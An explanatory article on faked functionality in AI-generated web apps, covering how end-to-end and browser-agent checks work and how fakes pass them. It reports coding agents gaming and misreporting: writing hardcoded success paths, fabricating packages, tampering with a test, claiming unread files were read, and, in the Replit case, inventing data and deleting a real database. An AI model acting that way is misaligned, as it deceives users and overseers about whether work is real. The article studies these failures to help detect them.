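# Faked functionality that passes end-to-end checks in generated applications

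## What does an end-to-end check of a generated app see?

A generated application is a program that an AI agent builds from a written description of what it should do. The agent chooses the code, the database and the interface. This is called "vibe coding", and many people who do it cannot read the code, so they judge the app by opening it and clicking around. Automated graders often work the same way. In an end-to-end check, they operate the app as a user would and judge it by what appears.

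An app can show the right result on screen without doing the work that should produce it. For example, a booking site can display a thank-you message for an appointment it never recorded. Functionality is faked when a feature's visible result does not come from the process that the request says should produce it. A false pass occurs when a test returns "works" for a feature that does not work. Fakes take several forms, from fixed answers in the code to invented records.

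### The three layers of a web app

Most web applications have an interface, a server and a database. The interface is code that runs in the visitor's browser and draws the page. The server is a program on another machine that takes requests from the browser and applies the app's rules to them. The database stores the records. Krishnan (2025) notes in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* that most apps are not just a front end, "as some vibe-coding tools might have you believe", and that they may also call outside services for jobs such as payment and email.

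In an appointment-booking app for a barber shop, for example, a visitor books a slot, the number of free slots falls by one, the owner sees the booking on a private page, and the app emails the visitor a confirmation.

Suppose the visitor picks Tuesday at 10:00, types a name and an email address, and clicks "Book this slot". Code in the browser sends those values to the server in a network request. The server checks that the email address has the right format and queries the database to see whether the slot is still free. If the slot is free, the server adds a row to the database containing the slot, the name and the address. It then passes a message to a mail service and sends the browser a success reply. When the reply arrives, the browser code displays "Booking confirmed".

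Everything afterwards depends on the row. It will still be there if the visitor closes the page or the server restarts. This is called persistence. When the next visitor opens the page, the server counts the rows for Tuesday and sends back a lower number of free slots. The owner's page reads the same rows.

When a visitor makes a booking, only the click and the confirmation appear on their screen. Browser code can display "Booking confirmed" as soon as the visitor clicks, without sending a request to a server or adding a row to a database.

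### How an agent builds one, and why unit tests do not fit

A request for the booking app might read: "I run a barber shop. Customers should be able to book a free half-hour slot, see how many are left that day and get a confirmation email. I need a page with all my bookings." Real requests are often shorter. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) collected 369 of them from live traffic on an in-house site for comparing models. Their median length was 105 characters, and 63.4% left something unspecified. Benchmark requests tend to be more detailed, but they too describe the app from the user's point of view. In *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), an agent extends the same app over ten successive requests, each of which specifies the behavior but never the files, components or layout.

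*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the testing company Vals AI, has 100 app specifications. In the building stage, the agent gets one specification and a sealed-off computing environment with a terminal and a browser. It also gets working credentials for a database service, a payment service in test mode and a mail server that catches outgoing messages. It has up to five hours, and nobody answers questions. It writes files, runs them, reads the error messages, tries the app in the browser and repairs what failed.

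Two agents given the same request can write very different programs. One may store bookings in a table called "appointments" and put a small server program in front of it. Another may call the table "reservations" and have the browser code write directly to the database service, with hardly any server code.

The usual way of grading code does not work with that freedom. Copes explains in *Playwright tutorial* that a unit test checks one function in isolation. For the booking app, it might call a function named createBooking with a free slot and expect a new row. But whoever writes the test beforehand has to know the function's name and what it returns. Krishnan ran into this problem while designing Vibe Code Bench. The Vals AI team could not define the tests without knowing the program's structure or the names of its endpoints (the addresses at which a server accepts requests). Dictating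 the names in the request would have made it unlike anything a real user writes. The team tried having language models generate the tests after seeing the finished code. It experimented with unit tests, scripted browser tests and instructions for a browser agent, and kept only the browser-agent instructions.

A grader that only reads the source code has a different weakness, because it may give credit for features that users can't reach. Liu and colleagues give the example of a broken button on the entry page that blocks every feature behind it. This is a good reason to grade the running app from the outside.

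### The scripted browser test

The older kind of end-to-end check is a scripted browser test, a short program that drives a real browser through fixed steps. Playwright is a widely used tool for writing one. A basic test of the booking app could look like this:

```js
test('a visitor can book a slot', async ({ page }) => {
  await page.goto('http://localhost:4173/');
  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Tuesday 10:00' }).click();
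  await page.getByLabel('Name').fill('Ada Park');
  await page.getByLabel('Email').fill('ada@example.com');
  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Book this slot' }).click();
  await expect(page.getByText('Booking confirmed')).toBeVisible();
});
```

The test opens the app, picks a slot, fills in two fields and clicks the button. Only the last line checks a result.

Playwright's *Auto-waiting* documentation defines what the tool checks before each action. Before a click, Playwright checks that the description in the script matches exactly one element on the page, and that this element is visible, at rest, enabled and not covered by anything else. Before filling in a field, it checks that the field is visible, enabled and editable. A pass therefore establishes that the form exists and that a user could operate it.

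The final check is weaker than it looks. Playwright's *LocatorAssertions* defines toBeVisible as a check for "an attached and visible DOM node", where the DOM is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. "Visible" here means that the element takes up some area and that the page's styling does not set its visibility to hidden, so fully transparent text counts as visible. The text search accepts a substring unless the test specifies an exact match, so "Booking confirmed: no" would pass. The check also retries until it succeeds or runs out of time, so the test may pass if the words appear briefly before an error message replaces them.

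A pass means that the form was usable and that, at some moment after the last click began, the page contained an element of non-zero size whose text included "Booking confirmed". A button whose only code writes those two words onto the page would therefore pass. The pass does not establish that a request left the browser or that the database has a new row. The count of free slots may be unchanged, the owner's page may be empty, and there may be no email.

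All of this is proper use of the tool. Playwright's *Best Practices* recommends testing what the user sees and avoiding details such as function names. It also advises against testing other companies' services, and suggests giving the app a prepared response instead. This is called a mock, and it is legitimate in testing. The advice suits a team that wrote its own server, because tests that depend on function names break whenever someone renames a function, and the team can cover the server with other tests. The barber who receives a generated app has no other tests and doesn't know what the server does or whether there is one.

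### The browser agent with a test plan

A script also relies on assumptions about the page. The script above fails if the building agent labeled its button "Reserve", even if the app works. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), which summarizes an engineering post by the app-building company Replit, gives this as the reason scripts with fixed element descriptions do not work for apps whose structure the agent chooses.

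The alternative is a browser agent, an AI model that operates a web page by clicking, typing and reading. It gets a test plan in ordinary language and finds the button itself. For the booking app, the plan might be to choose Tuesday at 10:00, submit the form under the name Ada Park, and verify that a confirmation appears. The agent can use a button labelled "Reserve" as well as one labelled "Book this slot", and it may accept "See you on Tuesday!" in place of "Booking confirmed". *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) grades apps this way. Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check* mentions a barber shop booking system among the tasks and gives clicking through a booking flow as an example of a test.

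The plans in Vibe Code Bench contain 964 workflows, each a sequence of small steps. In one workflow, for a short-message social network, the browser agent signs up, publishes a post about gardening, and verifies that the post appears in the feed and then on the member's public profile. The agent starts every workflow in a fresh browser session and marks each step as passed or failed. EvoWeb pairs an operation on the page with an expected outcome, and its browser agent returns YES, PARTIAL or NO. Liu and colleagues use one agent to explore the app as a tester, without seeing the acceptance criteria, and a second to judge the recorded evidence against those criteria afterward.

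The method has become cheaper. Krishnan put the cost of grading at 10 to 20 dollars per app in November 2025, often more than the cost of building the app. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) puts it at about 2 dollars. On that version's leaderboard of December 3, 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 83.52%, which is the share of each app's tests in which every step succeeded, averaged over apps.

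A browser agent reads the page more flexibly than a script does, but in these set-ups it still reads only the page. A good plan can have it check more than one place, as the gardening test does. If the plan stops at the confirmation message, the test provides no evidence beyond that message.

Much of the work on making these graders reliable has focused on false failures rather than false passes. Liu and colleagues note that a check may fail because the app lacks the feature or only because the testing agent did not find it. Vals AI now has a second model review every failed check against the screenshots and page records, and counts the failure only if that evidence supports it. It describes no similar review for passed checks.

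High agreement with human testers doesn't show that an end-to-end check can detect faked functionality either. Zhong and colleagues report 99% agreement with human experts over 1,082 test steps. In Tran and colleagues' study, the browser agent used as grader agreed with human reviewers on 86.4% of steps, while the reviewers agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6%. But those reviewers used only the user-facing app, without access to the code or the browser's developer console. Their agreement with the agent is good evidence that it reads screens about as well as people do, but a person and an agent who see the same convincing fake will both conclude that it works.

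Tran and colleagues anticipated fakes. They strictly forbid the building agent to use mocks or stubs (a stub is a function or screen that exists in name but does little or nothing), including hardcoded success for a checkout and pretended emails. They also warn that submissions that bypass the real services will be rejected. But the scoring procedure in the paper only starts the app, runs the browser agent through the plans and counts the steps that succeed. It doesn't inspect the code or query the database to check whether the building agent obeyed.

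The same limit affects the benchmark's failure counts. Among failed workflows in apps that started, Tran and colleagues attribute 46.7% to missing features and only 1.9% to wrong data or faulty backend logic. Backend faults may be that rare, or the checks may have missed some, since a fault that left the screen looking right would not have made a workflow fail and so would not have been counted.

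### The screen as a proxy

The barber wants a customer to turn up at 10:00 on Tuesday and nobody else to have the same slot. That is hard to measure, so the check uses an easier proxy, the words on a page. This is a decent proxy in an honestly built app, where the words appear as a result of the booking, but not in an app where something else can produce them.

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a stated goal without achieving its purpose. Reward hacking is the same behavior where the goal is a score, in particular the reward used to train an AI model. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Neither requires intent to deceive. A booking button that makes no booking scores a point on the basic test whether the agent ran out of time or has learned that graders look for confirmation messages, though the two cases would need different remedies.

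Some invented numbers show how little a pass can reveal. Say that out of 100 booking features 70 work, 20 are visibly broken and 10 are convincing fakes. A screen-level check that makes no mistakes of its own fails the 20 and passes the other 80, so one pass in eight is false. Running it again gives the same 80. In terms of probability:

odds of real against fake, after a pass = odds before × P(pass | real) / P(pass | fake)

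For a convincing fake, both probabilities are close to 1, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds stay at seven to one. The check helps rule out broken features but not convincing fakes. To change the odds, it would have to include an observation that a fake is likely to get wrong, such as the owner's list of bookings or the customer's inbox.

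## What forms does faked functionality take, and why does each pass?

A feature is fake if its visible result would be the same without the process that the request calls for. Suppose someone disconnects the booking app's database and a visitor then clicks "Book this slot". In a working app, the server can't save the booking, so the visitor gets an error or waits indefinitely. If "Booking confirmed" appears anyway, the feature is fake, because the message doesn't depend on a booking being saved.

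Deciding which process a request calls for takes some interpretation. The barber asked for a page with all the shop's bookings and didn't mention a database, but the request implies storage because a list of bookings that empties overnight is useless to a shop. A tip calculator, by contrast, can run entirely in the browser without faking anything, because nobody expects it to store last week's tips.

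The definition applies to one feature at a time, since an app can store its bookings properly and fake its emails.

### Fakes in the browser

Genuine browser code shows the confirmation only after the server responds. In the snippets below, `readForm` collects the slot, the name and the email address, and `message` is an empty paragraph under the form.

```js
form.onsubmit = async (event) => {
  event.preventDefault(); // stay on this page
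  const reply = await fetch('/api/bookings', {
    method: 'POST',
    headers: { 'Content-Type': 'application/json' },
    body: JSON.stringify(readForm()),
  });
  message.textContent = reply.ok ? 'Booking confirmed' : 'Booking failed';
};
```

The value `reply.ok` is true only if the server's reply carries a success code. The simplest fake leaves the server out:

```js
form.onsubmit = (event) => {
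  event.preventDefault();
  message.textContent = 'Booking confirmed';
};
```

In the basic Playwright test, the last click runs this function, which writes the expected words into the empty paragraph. The test passes even though no request has left the browser.

A slightly better fake remembers the booking in the page's own memory:

```js
const bookings = [];
form.onsubmit = (event) => {
  event.preventDefault();
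  bookings.push(readForm());
  freeSlots.textContent = 16 - bookings.length;
  message.textContent = 'Booking confirmed';
};
```

The basic test passes for the same reason as before. A stricter test that also checks whether the number of free slots falls from 16 to 15 passes too, because the page does the subtraction itself. The owner's list may even show Ada Park's booking, because in many modern apps clicking a menu item redraws part of the page without reloading it, so the array keeps its contents. Reloading the page restarts the script with an empty array.

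Data can survive a reload without reaching a server. Every browser offers websites a small store on the visitor's own device, called local storage:

```js
const bookings = JSON.parse(localStorage.getItem('bookings') ?? '[]');
form.onsubmit = (event) => {
  event.preventDefault();
  bookings.push(readForm());
  localStorage.setItem('bookings', JSON.stringify(bookings));
  message.textContent = 'Booking confirmed';
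};
```

The basic test passes again, and so does a version that reloads the page and checks for the booking. A tester who books as a customer and then opens the owner's page in the same browser will also see the booking. But the barber and the next customer are on other devices, each with its own empty local storage, so the barber can't see the booking and the next customer can also book Tuesday at 10:00.

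### Fakes on the server

The browser code can be entirely honest while the server behind it does too little. An honest server, stripped of its checks, would handle a booking like this:

```js
app.post('/api/bookings', async (req, res) => {
  const { slot, name, email } = req.body;
  await db.query(
    'INSERT INTO bookings (slot, name, email) VALUES ($1, $2, $3)',
    [slot, name, email]
  );
  await sendConfirmation(email, slot);
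  res.status(201).json({ status: 'confirmed' });
});
```

The line that sends the browser the code 201, which means "created", comes last, so it doesn't run if the database rejects the new row.

An agent can replace the database with a list in the server's memory:

```js
const bookings = [];
app.post('/api/bookings', (req, res) => {
  bookings.push(req.body);
  res.status(201).json({ status: 'confirmed' });
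});
app.get('/api/bookings', (req, res) => res.json(bookings));
```

During the basic test, the browser sends a request, the server adds the booking to a list in memory and replies with 201, and the browser displays the confirmation in response. This fake is hard to notice in ordinary use because all visitors share the list, the barber sees each booking from any device, and the data survives a reload. The bookings disappear when the server restarts, which may not happen until days after the barber has accepted the app.

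*Help with Migrating from MemStorage to PostgreSQL*, a thread on Replit's user forum, describes apps in this condition. One user had asked the agent to move an app from MemStorage, the in-memory list in the generated code, to PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Afterward, some parts of the app wrote to the database, some went through the list first, and some still used only the list. A restart would have erased only some of that app's new data. The thread also includes a defense of in-memory lists, on the grounds that they make an app faster when used with a database. A list in memory is therefore fake only when the request needs permanent storage and nothing provides it.

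A server can also skip the list and return a fixed answer:

```js
app.post('/api/bookings', (req, res) => {
  res.status(201).json({ id: 1, status: 'confirmed', name: req.body.name });
});
```

The basic test goes as it did with the temporary list. Someone who opened the browser's developer tools would see a real request go out and a success code come back. The reply includes the visitor's name, so a page that says "Thank you, Ada" would look right for every customer. The output changes with the input even though no booking is made.

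### Invented figures and swallowed errors

The owner's page gives an agent another opportunity. A dashboard needs numbers, and it is quicker to type them in than to count rows:

```js
const stats = { bookingsToday: 12, freeSlots: 4, newCustomers: 3 };
todayBox.textContent = `Bookings today: ${stats.bookingsToday}`;
```

The booking test doesn't open the dashboard, so it passes regardless. An equally basic test of the dashboard would also pass, because it would open the page and look for the words "Bookings today", which are there. Placeholder data like this may even have an advantage with a grader who judges by appearance, because a working dashboard in an app that nobody has used yet shows zeros and an empty table, while the fake one looks like it belongs to a business with customers.

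Some fakes appear only when something else breaks. Programmers wrap risky operations in an error handler, a block of code that runs if the operation fails. The handler can report the failure or cover it up:

```js
async function loadFreeSlots() {
  try {
    const reply = await fetch('/api/slots');
    if (!reply.ok) throw new Error(`Server replied ${reply.status}`);
    return await reply.json();
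  } catch (error) {
    return ['Tuesday 10:00', 'Tuesday 10:30', 'Tuesday 11:00'];
  }
}
```

Suppose the agent forgot to create the table of opening hours, so the call that fetches open slots fails while the rest of the server works. The error handler returns three invented slots, and the page draws a button for each. The test clicks "Tuesday 10:00" and reaches a confirmation. Without the handler, the button would not exist and the test would fail at its first click. A customer may now have a confirmed booking for a time when the shop is closed.

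DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, found a similar case while building more than 15 applications with five coding tools. A journal app had a "Generate AI Summary" button meant to send the user's entry to an AI service and return a short summary title. The agent had used a placeholder for the service's access key and hadn't asked for a real one, so the call failed and the user received a fixed text beginning "Today was a good day". That is a plausible summary of many journal entries, so a tester could accept it unless they tried an entry about a bad day.

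OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, includes a recommended prompt that forbids "broad try/catch blocks or success-shaped fallbacks" and tells the coding agent to surface errors explicitly. OpenAI presumably added this instruction because it had seen agents write such code, though the guide gives no figures on how often they do.

### Features that always report success

Much of what an app does happens outside it, where neither the visitor nor the test is looking. The honest server above calls a function named `sendConfirmation`. The function could be this:

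```js
async function sendConfirmation(email, slot) {
  console.log(`Confirmation for ${slot} sent to ${email}`);
  return { success: true };
}
```

A faked email function writes a line to the server's log and contacts no mail service. In the basic test, the server stores a real row, calls the function, gets a success value and replies with 201. The test passes, and everything except the email works. A payment function can be faked the same way, by returning "paid" without contacting the payment service, as can an AI feature, by giving one stock answer to every question.

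In *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t*, the developer Roland Leth (2026) describes running into a borderline case. A feature on a personal site notified search engines whenever a page changed and then displayed how many pages it had submitted. That number counted attempts, all of which the search service was rejecting. In the same week, a control for clearing stored copies of pages reported success for page names that didn't exist. Leth later found three features from one quarter with the same defect.

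The feature contacted the service, so the submission was broken rather than faked. But the success report was fake by the test of dependence, because the screen would have shown the same number whether the service accepted every page or none.

A stub that does nothing can pass a test that only checks for errors. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found this outside web apps, when agents rebuilt command-line utilities without being able to inspect or run the originals. The agents' version of `less`, a program for paging through text files, accepted eleven options without an error but did nothing with them. The agents sometimes declared a feature complete when they had only stubbed it or written part of it. Their own tests did little to catch these gaps. One program passed all of them but could at first build little beyond a simple C program, and finding and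 filling the gaps took about another week.

### Replacing a missing component

Apps rely on packages, which are pieces of software that other people have written and published. Suppose the barber wants text-message reminders through the shop's phone company, and the company gives its package (call it `shopline-sms`) only to registered customers. The agent has no account. The server's code imports the package, so without it the server crashes on starting and the basic test fails at its first line. The agent can report the problem or write the package itself:

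```js
// node_modules/shopline-sms/index.js
export async function sendText(number, text) {
  return { delivered: true };
}
```

Now the import succeeds, the server starts, and every call to `sendText` returns a success, so the basic test passes. A test written specifically for the reminders may also pass, because it runs against the agent's replacement. This kind of fake, a fabricated dependency, can be harder to find than the others because the app's own code looks exactly as it would if the real package were there.

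Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, measured how often agents do this. The agents in the study have a narrower job than building an app. They receive an existing code repository and must install whatever it needs so that its tests can run. Matter built four Python repositories for which this was impossible. Each needed a made-up package that the agent couldn't legitimately get:

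- The package for flowlog was on a private server that required a login.
- The package for sentinelclaim was on a server reachable only from inside a company's network.
- The package for feedpin came only from a vendor, for example after registration.
- The package for certpin was on a vendor's server whose security certificate ordinary machines don't trust.

A file in each repository explained where the package normally came from. It did not forbid writing a replacement.

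The tests could pass only if the agent had written a stand-in or altered the tests, so a pass was evidence of fabrication. Matter ignored the systems' own reports of success and ran the tests on whatever the agent had left behind. A refusal, a stall or a timeout counted as "not fabricated".

Matter first tried two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, with several models. The execution records showed the same sequence in both. The agent tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a local stub. Almost every one of these first runs ended in fabrication, and most agents never opened the file that explained where the package came from. For the later experiments Matter also wrote a plainer system, MinimalSetupAgent, which gives the model a command line and a way to finish with an explanation. These are the results of the larger experiments when no rule prohibited replacements:

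| System and model | Condition | Runs that fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| SetupX, Qwen3.5 Plus | Original or shortened prompt | 16 of 16 |
| SetupX, Qwen3.5 Plus | Neutral text added to the documentation | 24 of 24 |
| MinimalSetupAgent | Told to make the tests pass | 24 of 24 |
| MinimalSetupAgent | Told to report whether the tests pass | 24 of 24 |
| MinimalSetupAgent, Qwen3.5 Plus | More realistic repositories | 16 of 16 |
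| MinimalSetupAgent, GPT-5.6 Luna | More realistic repositories | 16 of 16 |
| Repo2Run, Qwen3.5 Plus | More realistic repositories | 15 of 16 |
| SetupX, Qwen3.5 Plus | More realistic repositories | 15 of 16 |

In the fourth row, the agents only had to report whether the tests passed, so "no" would have been a complete and correct answer, but all 24 wrote a replacement anyway. Matter made the repositories more realistic for the last four rows because an agent in an earlier run had remarked that the repository looked like a test set-up, but the rates barely changed. Instructions against fabrication, combined with a clear way to report the problem, brought the count to zero in some set-ups.

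Both systems mostly marked the fabricated runs as successes. Repo2Run's own check has the testing tool import the test files and list the tests without running them, so a stub with the right name passes. SetupX's result is more surprising because it runs the tests, has one AI model look for problems in the finished set-up, including in the set-up agent's actions, and has another judge whether those problems are real. Matter still observed it reporting success when the tests had passed against a fabricated package.

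These rates apply to cases where an honest success was impossible, so they don't measure how often agents fake functionality in ordinary work. Agents configured the control repository, for which a proper set-up existed, in every graded run. SetupX also found the correct component in public sources for three well-known repositories from which Matter had removed it. There were few impossible cases, and the larger experiments used only two models. The study does show that these agents nearly always wrote the missing part themselves when they were stuck.

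An agent that wrote a stub and then explained in its final message that the real package was missing would count as having fabricated, just like an agent that didn't mention it. Those outcomes are very different for someone deciding whether to trust the result. Matter did not review the records of every run, so the counts leave open how often each occurred.

### Mocks, seed data and prototypes

Almost every snippet above would be good practice in some setting. In *Mastering Frontend Testing*, Hu (2024) teaches several of the same techniques to developers whose server isn't ready yet, using a book library as the example. The quickest method is to replace the network request with two hard-coded books, which is the dashboard fake with different data. Hu calls this destructive and unsuitable for long-term use. The second method reads the books from a saved file, and Hu advises against merging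 that code into the shared project. The better methods keep the stand-in out of the app. For example, a test double intercepts the request while a test runs and supplies a prepared reply.

Mocks usually belong in tests. *MockMaster* (2026) automates mocking by intercepting a program's calls to outside services during testing and returning replies generated by a language model, which it caches for later runs. The program still contains the call to the real service. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analyzed more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely than other authors to add mocks to tests. It recommends that people review these mocks, since a test that mocks too much may exercise very little of the program.

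A whole application can be an openly disclosed mock. *CUA-Gym* (2026) provides imitation web apps for training AI models that operate computers. They have no sign-in, their data is synthetic and lasts for one session, and stubs with predictable results replace features such as payment. The documentation lists every one of these departures, and the training depends on them. The same departures would be fakes in a shop that someone had ordered as a working product. *SentinelBench* (2026) gives its ten replicas of popular web apps a real server and a database, but still warns that they present "a convincing facade" and advises against deploying them as production apps.

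Seed data, the records a developer loads into a new database so that the app doesn't start empty, is similar. Replit's tutorial for a car-booking app suggests a one-time script that loads the owner's real cars, and tells the owner to remove test accounts and sample reservations before publishing. Before the tutorial adds a database, the app is a prototype whose reservations "only live in the browser" and disappear on a refresh, and the tutorial says so. The prototype's code would be the page-memory fake if it were delivered to the barber as a finished booking system.

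You can't tell from the code whether something is a fake, because that depends on what the user asked for and what the agent disclosed. If the barber asks for a clickable mock-up to show a business partner, invented bookings are part of the request. If the barber asks for a working app and the agent writes, "I had no mail account to use, so confirmation emails are not being sent", the app is unfinished and the barber knows it, but the same app would be a fake if the agent hadn't disclosed this.

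The disclosure has to reach the person who relies on the app. A code comment reading "replace with real data" doesn't help an owner who can't read code. *FullStack-Agent* (2026) sets a reasonable standard in its builder's prompt, which requires the agent to "clearly indicate the placeholders used" when it can't generate simple assets. Telling the owner doesn't affect an automated test, however. A browser agent that reads only the page will pass a stubbed email feature even if the building agent disclosed the stub in its final message.

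Agents may not tell the user when they have faked something. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs the agent skipped some files. In about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user, and often it wrote that it had read everything. The rate may not carry over to building apps, but failing to report a faked feature is the same kind of omission.

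Fallbacks are the hardest case. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game in which a small language model writes the hints. If the model fails, the game shows a generic hint from a template, and the player "may not even notice". The structure is very close to that of the journal app's fixed summary, but it would be odd to call the hint a fake, because the developers chose this fallback and a generic hint is still a hint, so the player can continue the game. The journal app's "Today was a good day" doesn't summarize the user's entry at all.

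### Bugs and altered tests

With an ordinary bug, the process exists but gets something wrong. In DAPLab's example, a shop should take 10% off any order above $40, but the agent's code takes 10% off each item above $40. The total is wrong, but it comes from the actual cart and changes when the cart changes. The lab also describes a second version of the journal app, in which the summary fails and the page stays on "Generating…". Hiding the error is bad design, but the app doesn't display a result, so the basic test would fail.

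A bug can look much like a canned answer from the outside. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four queries to a commercial search service with filters for seniority and company size. A query for "vp" at companies in the range "51,200" returned 28,417 results. With the range written as "51-200", it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no range at all, because the service ignored a filter it couldn't read. Every reply carried the success code 200 and no error message. The results still came from a real search, since the filter works when the query uses the expected format, and a canned answer would have been the same for all four queries.

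Tampering changes the check instead of the app. An agent could delete the last line of the booking test, or edit it to look for "Booking failed". Tampering can occur together with a fabricated dependency, as it did in one of Matter's runs. Matter had added a security check to nonebot2, an existing project, that compared a signature with one derived from a secret key, and the key was not in the repository. SetupX searched for the key and tried to guess it. Then it invented a key, fabricated a package that returned it, and tampered with the test by changing the expected signature to match. An agent needs access to the test to tamper with it, but not to make a button that writes "Booking confirmed" on the page.

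## What have developers and app-building companies reported?

Replit's agent builds web apps for people who mostly can't program. In *The Three Pillars of Autonomy*, a conference talk about the agent, Catasta (2025) called features that only look finished "painted doors". Some are buttons with no code attached, and others are screens that show mock data instead of database records. In December 2025, Replit's engineers called the same problem "Potemkin interfaces", and their examples also included links that go nowhere.

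Some painted doors fail an end-to-end check. If the barber's "Book this slot" button has no code attached, clicking it does nothing, no confirmation appears, and the basic test fails. A dead button goes unnoticed only if no test or user clicks it. Mock data, such as the invented figures on the owner's dashboard, can pass. Any count of painted doors therefore mixes faults that ordinary testing catches with faults that it misses.

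### Replit's own figures

Catasta also gave a broader figure, saying that more than 30% of individual features in Replit's internal evaluations were broken when the agent first connected them. Catasta added that almost every application therefore had at least one broken feature or painted door.

The second statement nearly follows from the first by arithmetic. If each feature has a 30% chance of being broken, independently of the others, then for an app with n features:

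chance that nothing is broken = 0.7ⁿ

That is about 17% for an app with five features and 3% for one with ten. Faults probably cluster in the harder apps, so more of the easy ones would have none, but at least one fault becomes likely with only a few features.

The 30% figure is hard to use. Catasta gave no sample size and didn't explain how Replit decided that a feature was broken. "Broken" covers ordinary bugs and dead buttons as well as fakes, so the share of fakes could be anywhere below 30%. The figure also describes first attempts, before the automated testing and repair that the talk then presented, so it doesn't estimate what customers received. It is also about a year old, which is a long time for coding agents. Replit was presenting a new testing tool and had some reason to make untested work look bad, though few companies volunteer such a high failure rate for their own product.

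Catasta said the first version of Replit's agent relied on users to click through the app and report what was wrong. Replit soon found that they didn't want to spend their time testing, and nobody tries every button and field. The people who depend most on the app's appearance are then shocked when they come across a painted door, a feature that looks real but doesn't work. Catasta thinks this is probably one reason many of them still don't trust coding agents.

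### Failures that a university lab went looking for

Researchers at DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind the journal-app example, built applications step by step with Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit. They made sure to test the most important features, which Replit's users wouldn't do, and recorded every failure, from small interface faults to crashes. They sorted the hundreds of failures into nine patterns, which they published in January 2026.

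Two of the patterns produce faked functionality. When an app uses outside services, agents may favor code that appears to change the interface over code that works, as in the journal app. Agents also often write just enough error handling for the app to run from end to end without crashing, and don't tell the user when something has gone wrong. DAPLab lists this suppression of errors among its three main findings. It contrasts the silent failures of vibe-coded apps with traditional bugs, which tend to show up as a crash or a line of red text.

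That contrast is somewhat overstated, since programmers were suppressing errors long before coding agents existed. But the lab's observation is good evidence because its researchers were looking for failures and could read the code. It is much weaker as a measurement, because DAPLab's summary table marks which patterns occurred with which tool but gives no counts. Most of the nine patterns also have little to do with faked functionality. One unrelated example is a calendar that the agent drew as a single column when the user wanted a grid.

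DAPLab also had no human programmers to compare the agents with. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* makes that comparison, but only for test code. Coding agents added mocks in 36% of the commits in which they worked on tests, compared with 26% for other authors. Within the same projects, the rates were 36% and 28%. These rates don't measure faked functionality, but they suggest that agents use stand-ins somewhat more readily than people do.

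Projects disagree about whether coding agents should use mocks in tests. In its instruction file for coding agents, the browser-use project prohibits mocking anything in tests. Home Assistant, a home-automation project, uses its equivalent file to instruct agents to mock outside services and use realistic data.

### Sample data that nobody noticed

Individual developers have described the same behavior in their own work. *After months with Claude Code, the biggest time sink isn't bugs* summarizes one account, in which an app was supposed to fetch data from an outside service but its login had failed from the start. An error handler caught each failure and returned sample data, which the app displayed as usual, and nobody noticed for three days.

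This is the swallowed-error fake from the booking app, and the developer complains that it wastes time. A crash with an error report might take five minutes to fix, while invented data can take an afternoon, and the search begins only after the wrong figures have caused trouble somewhere else. The developer objects only to hidden fallbacks. The proposed remedy is a rule in the agent's instruction file, "Fail Loud, Never Fake", which lets an app show old or substitute data if it displays a notice saying so.

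These details are somewhat uncertain because they come from a retelling. AI Productivity's *The Claude Code Problem No One Warns You About* appears to describe the same case, also with three days of wrong data, but says only that the agent "may have" switched to hardcoded samples after a failed call. In both accounts, the app ran, data appeared on the screen, and the developer believed it.

In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a system that groups a wiki's pages by topic. The natural tool was the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. Goedecke reports that agents given such a task usually also build a simpler fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, which runs if the first method fails. The pages are grouped either way, so the wiki's owner may not know which method was used.

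Goedecke has seen this constantly with Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. If they write an app that calls an AI model, it will probably return a fixed response when the call fails, and a program that collects data from a service may fill in some of the data with placeholders. Goedecke finds this most harmful in prototypes. A developer who is trying out an idea usually runs the program and judges the idea by the result, without reading the code line by line. If the program has quietly used a fallback, the developer is judging the fallback instead of the idea. Other users have complained about the same problem on a forum for the code editor Cursor, where the suggested fix was to repeat "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times in the request.

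The best-known case involved fabrication on a larger scale. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, began building a business app with Replit's agent on July 12, 2025, and posted about it publicly as he worked. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* reports that the agent added a database of 4,000 fictional people without being asked. About a week in, Lemkin noticed that it was producing fake data and fake reports, apparently to hide bugs, and that it had misstated the result of a unit test. The case became famous because the agent also deleted a database of real business contacts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the story and announced that the company would separate development databases from those of live apps. That change protects real records from deletion but wouldn't stop an agent from inventing data.

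An app can also pass its tests and be broken without containing faked functionality. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent's redesign of a set of web pages about festivals. The end-to-end suite had 543 passes and no failures, and the screenshots looked fine. Meiklejohn accepted the change, then opened the live site and found that the banner at the top was a solid black rectangle and the cards on the index page didn't respond to clicks. The rectangle came from an invalid color code, which is an ordinary bug. Meiklejohn noticed these faults right away, whereas the sample data in the earlier account went unnoticed for three days because nothing on the page looked wrong.

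### What people put in bug reports

Someone who catches an agent faking functionality may report it to the company that makes the agent. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues from the public trackers of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety problems in ordinary use. This left 789 issues, of which human reviewers confirmed 547.

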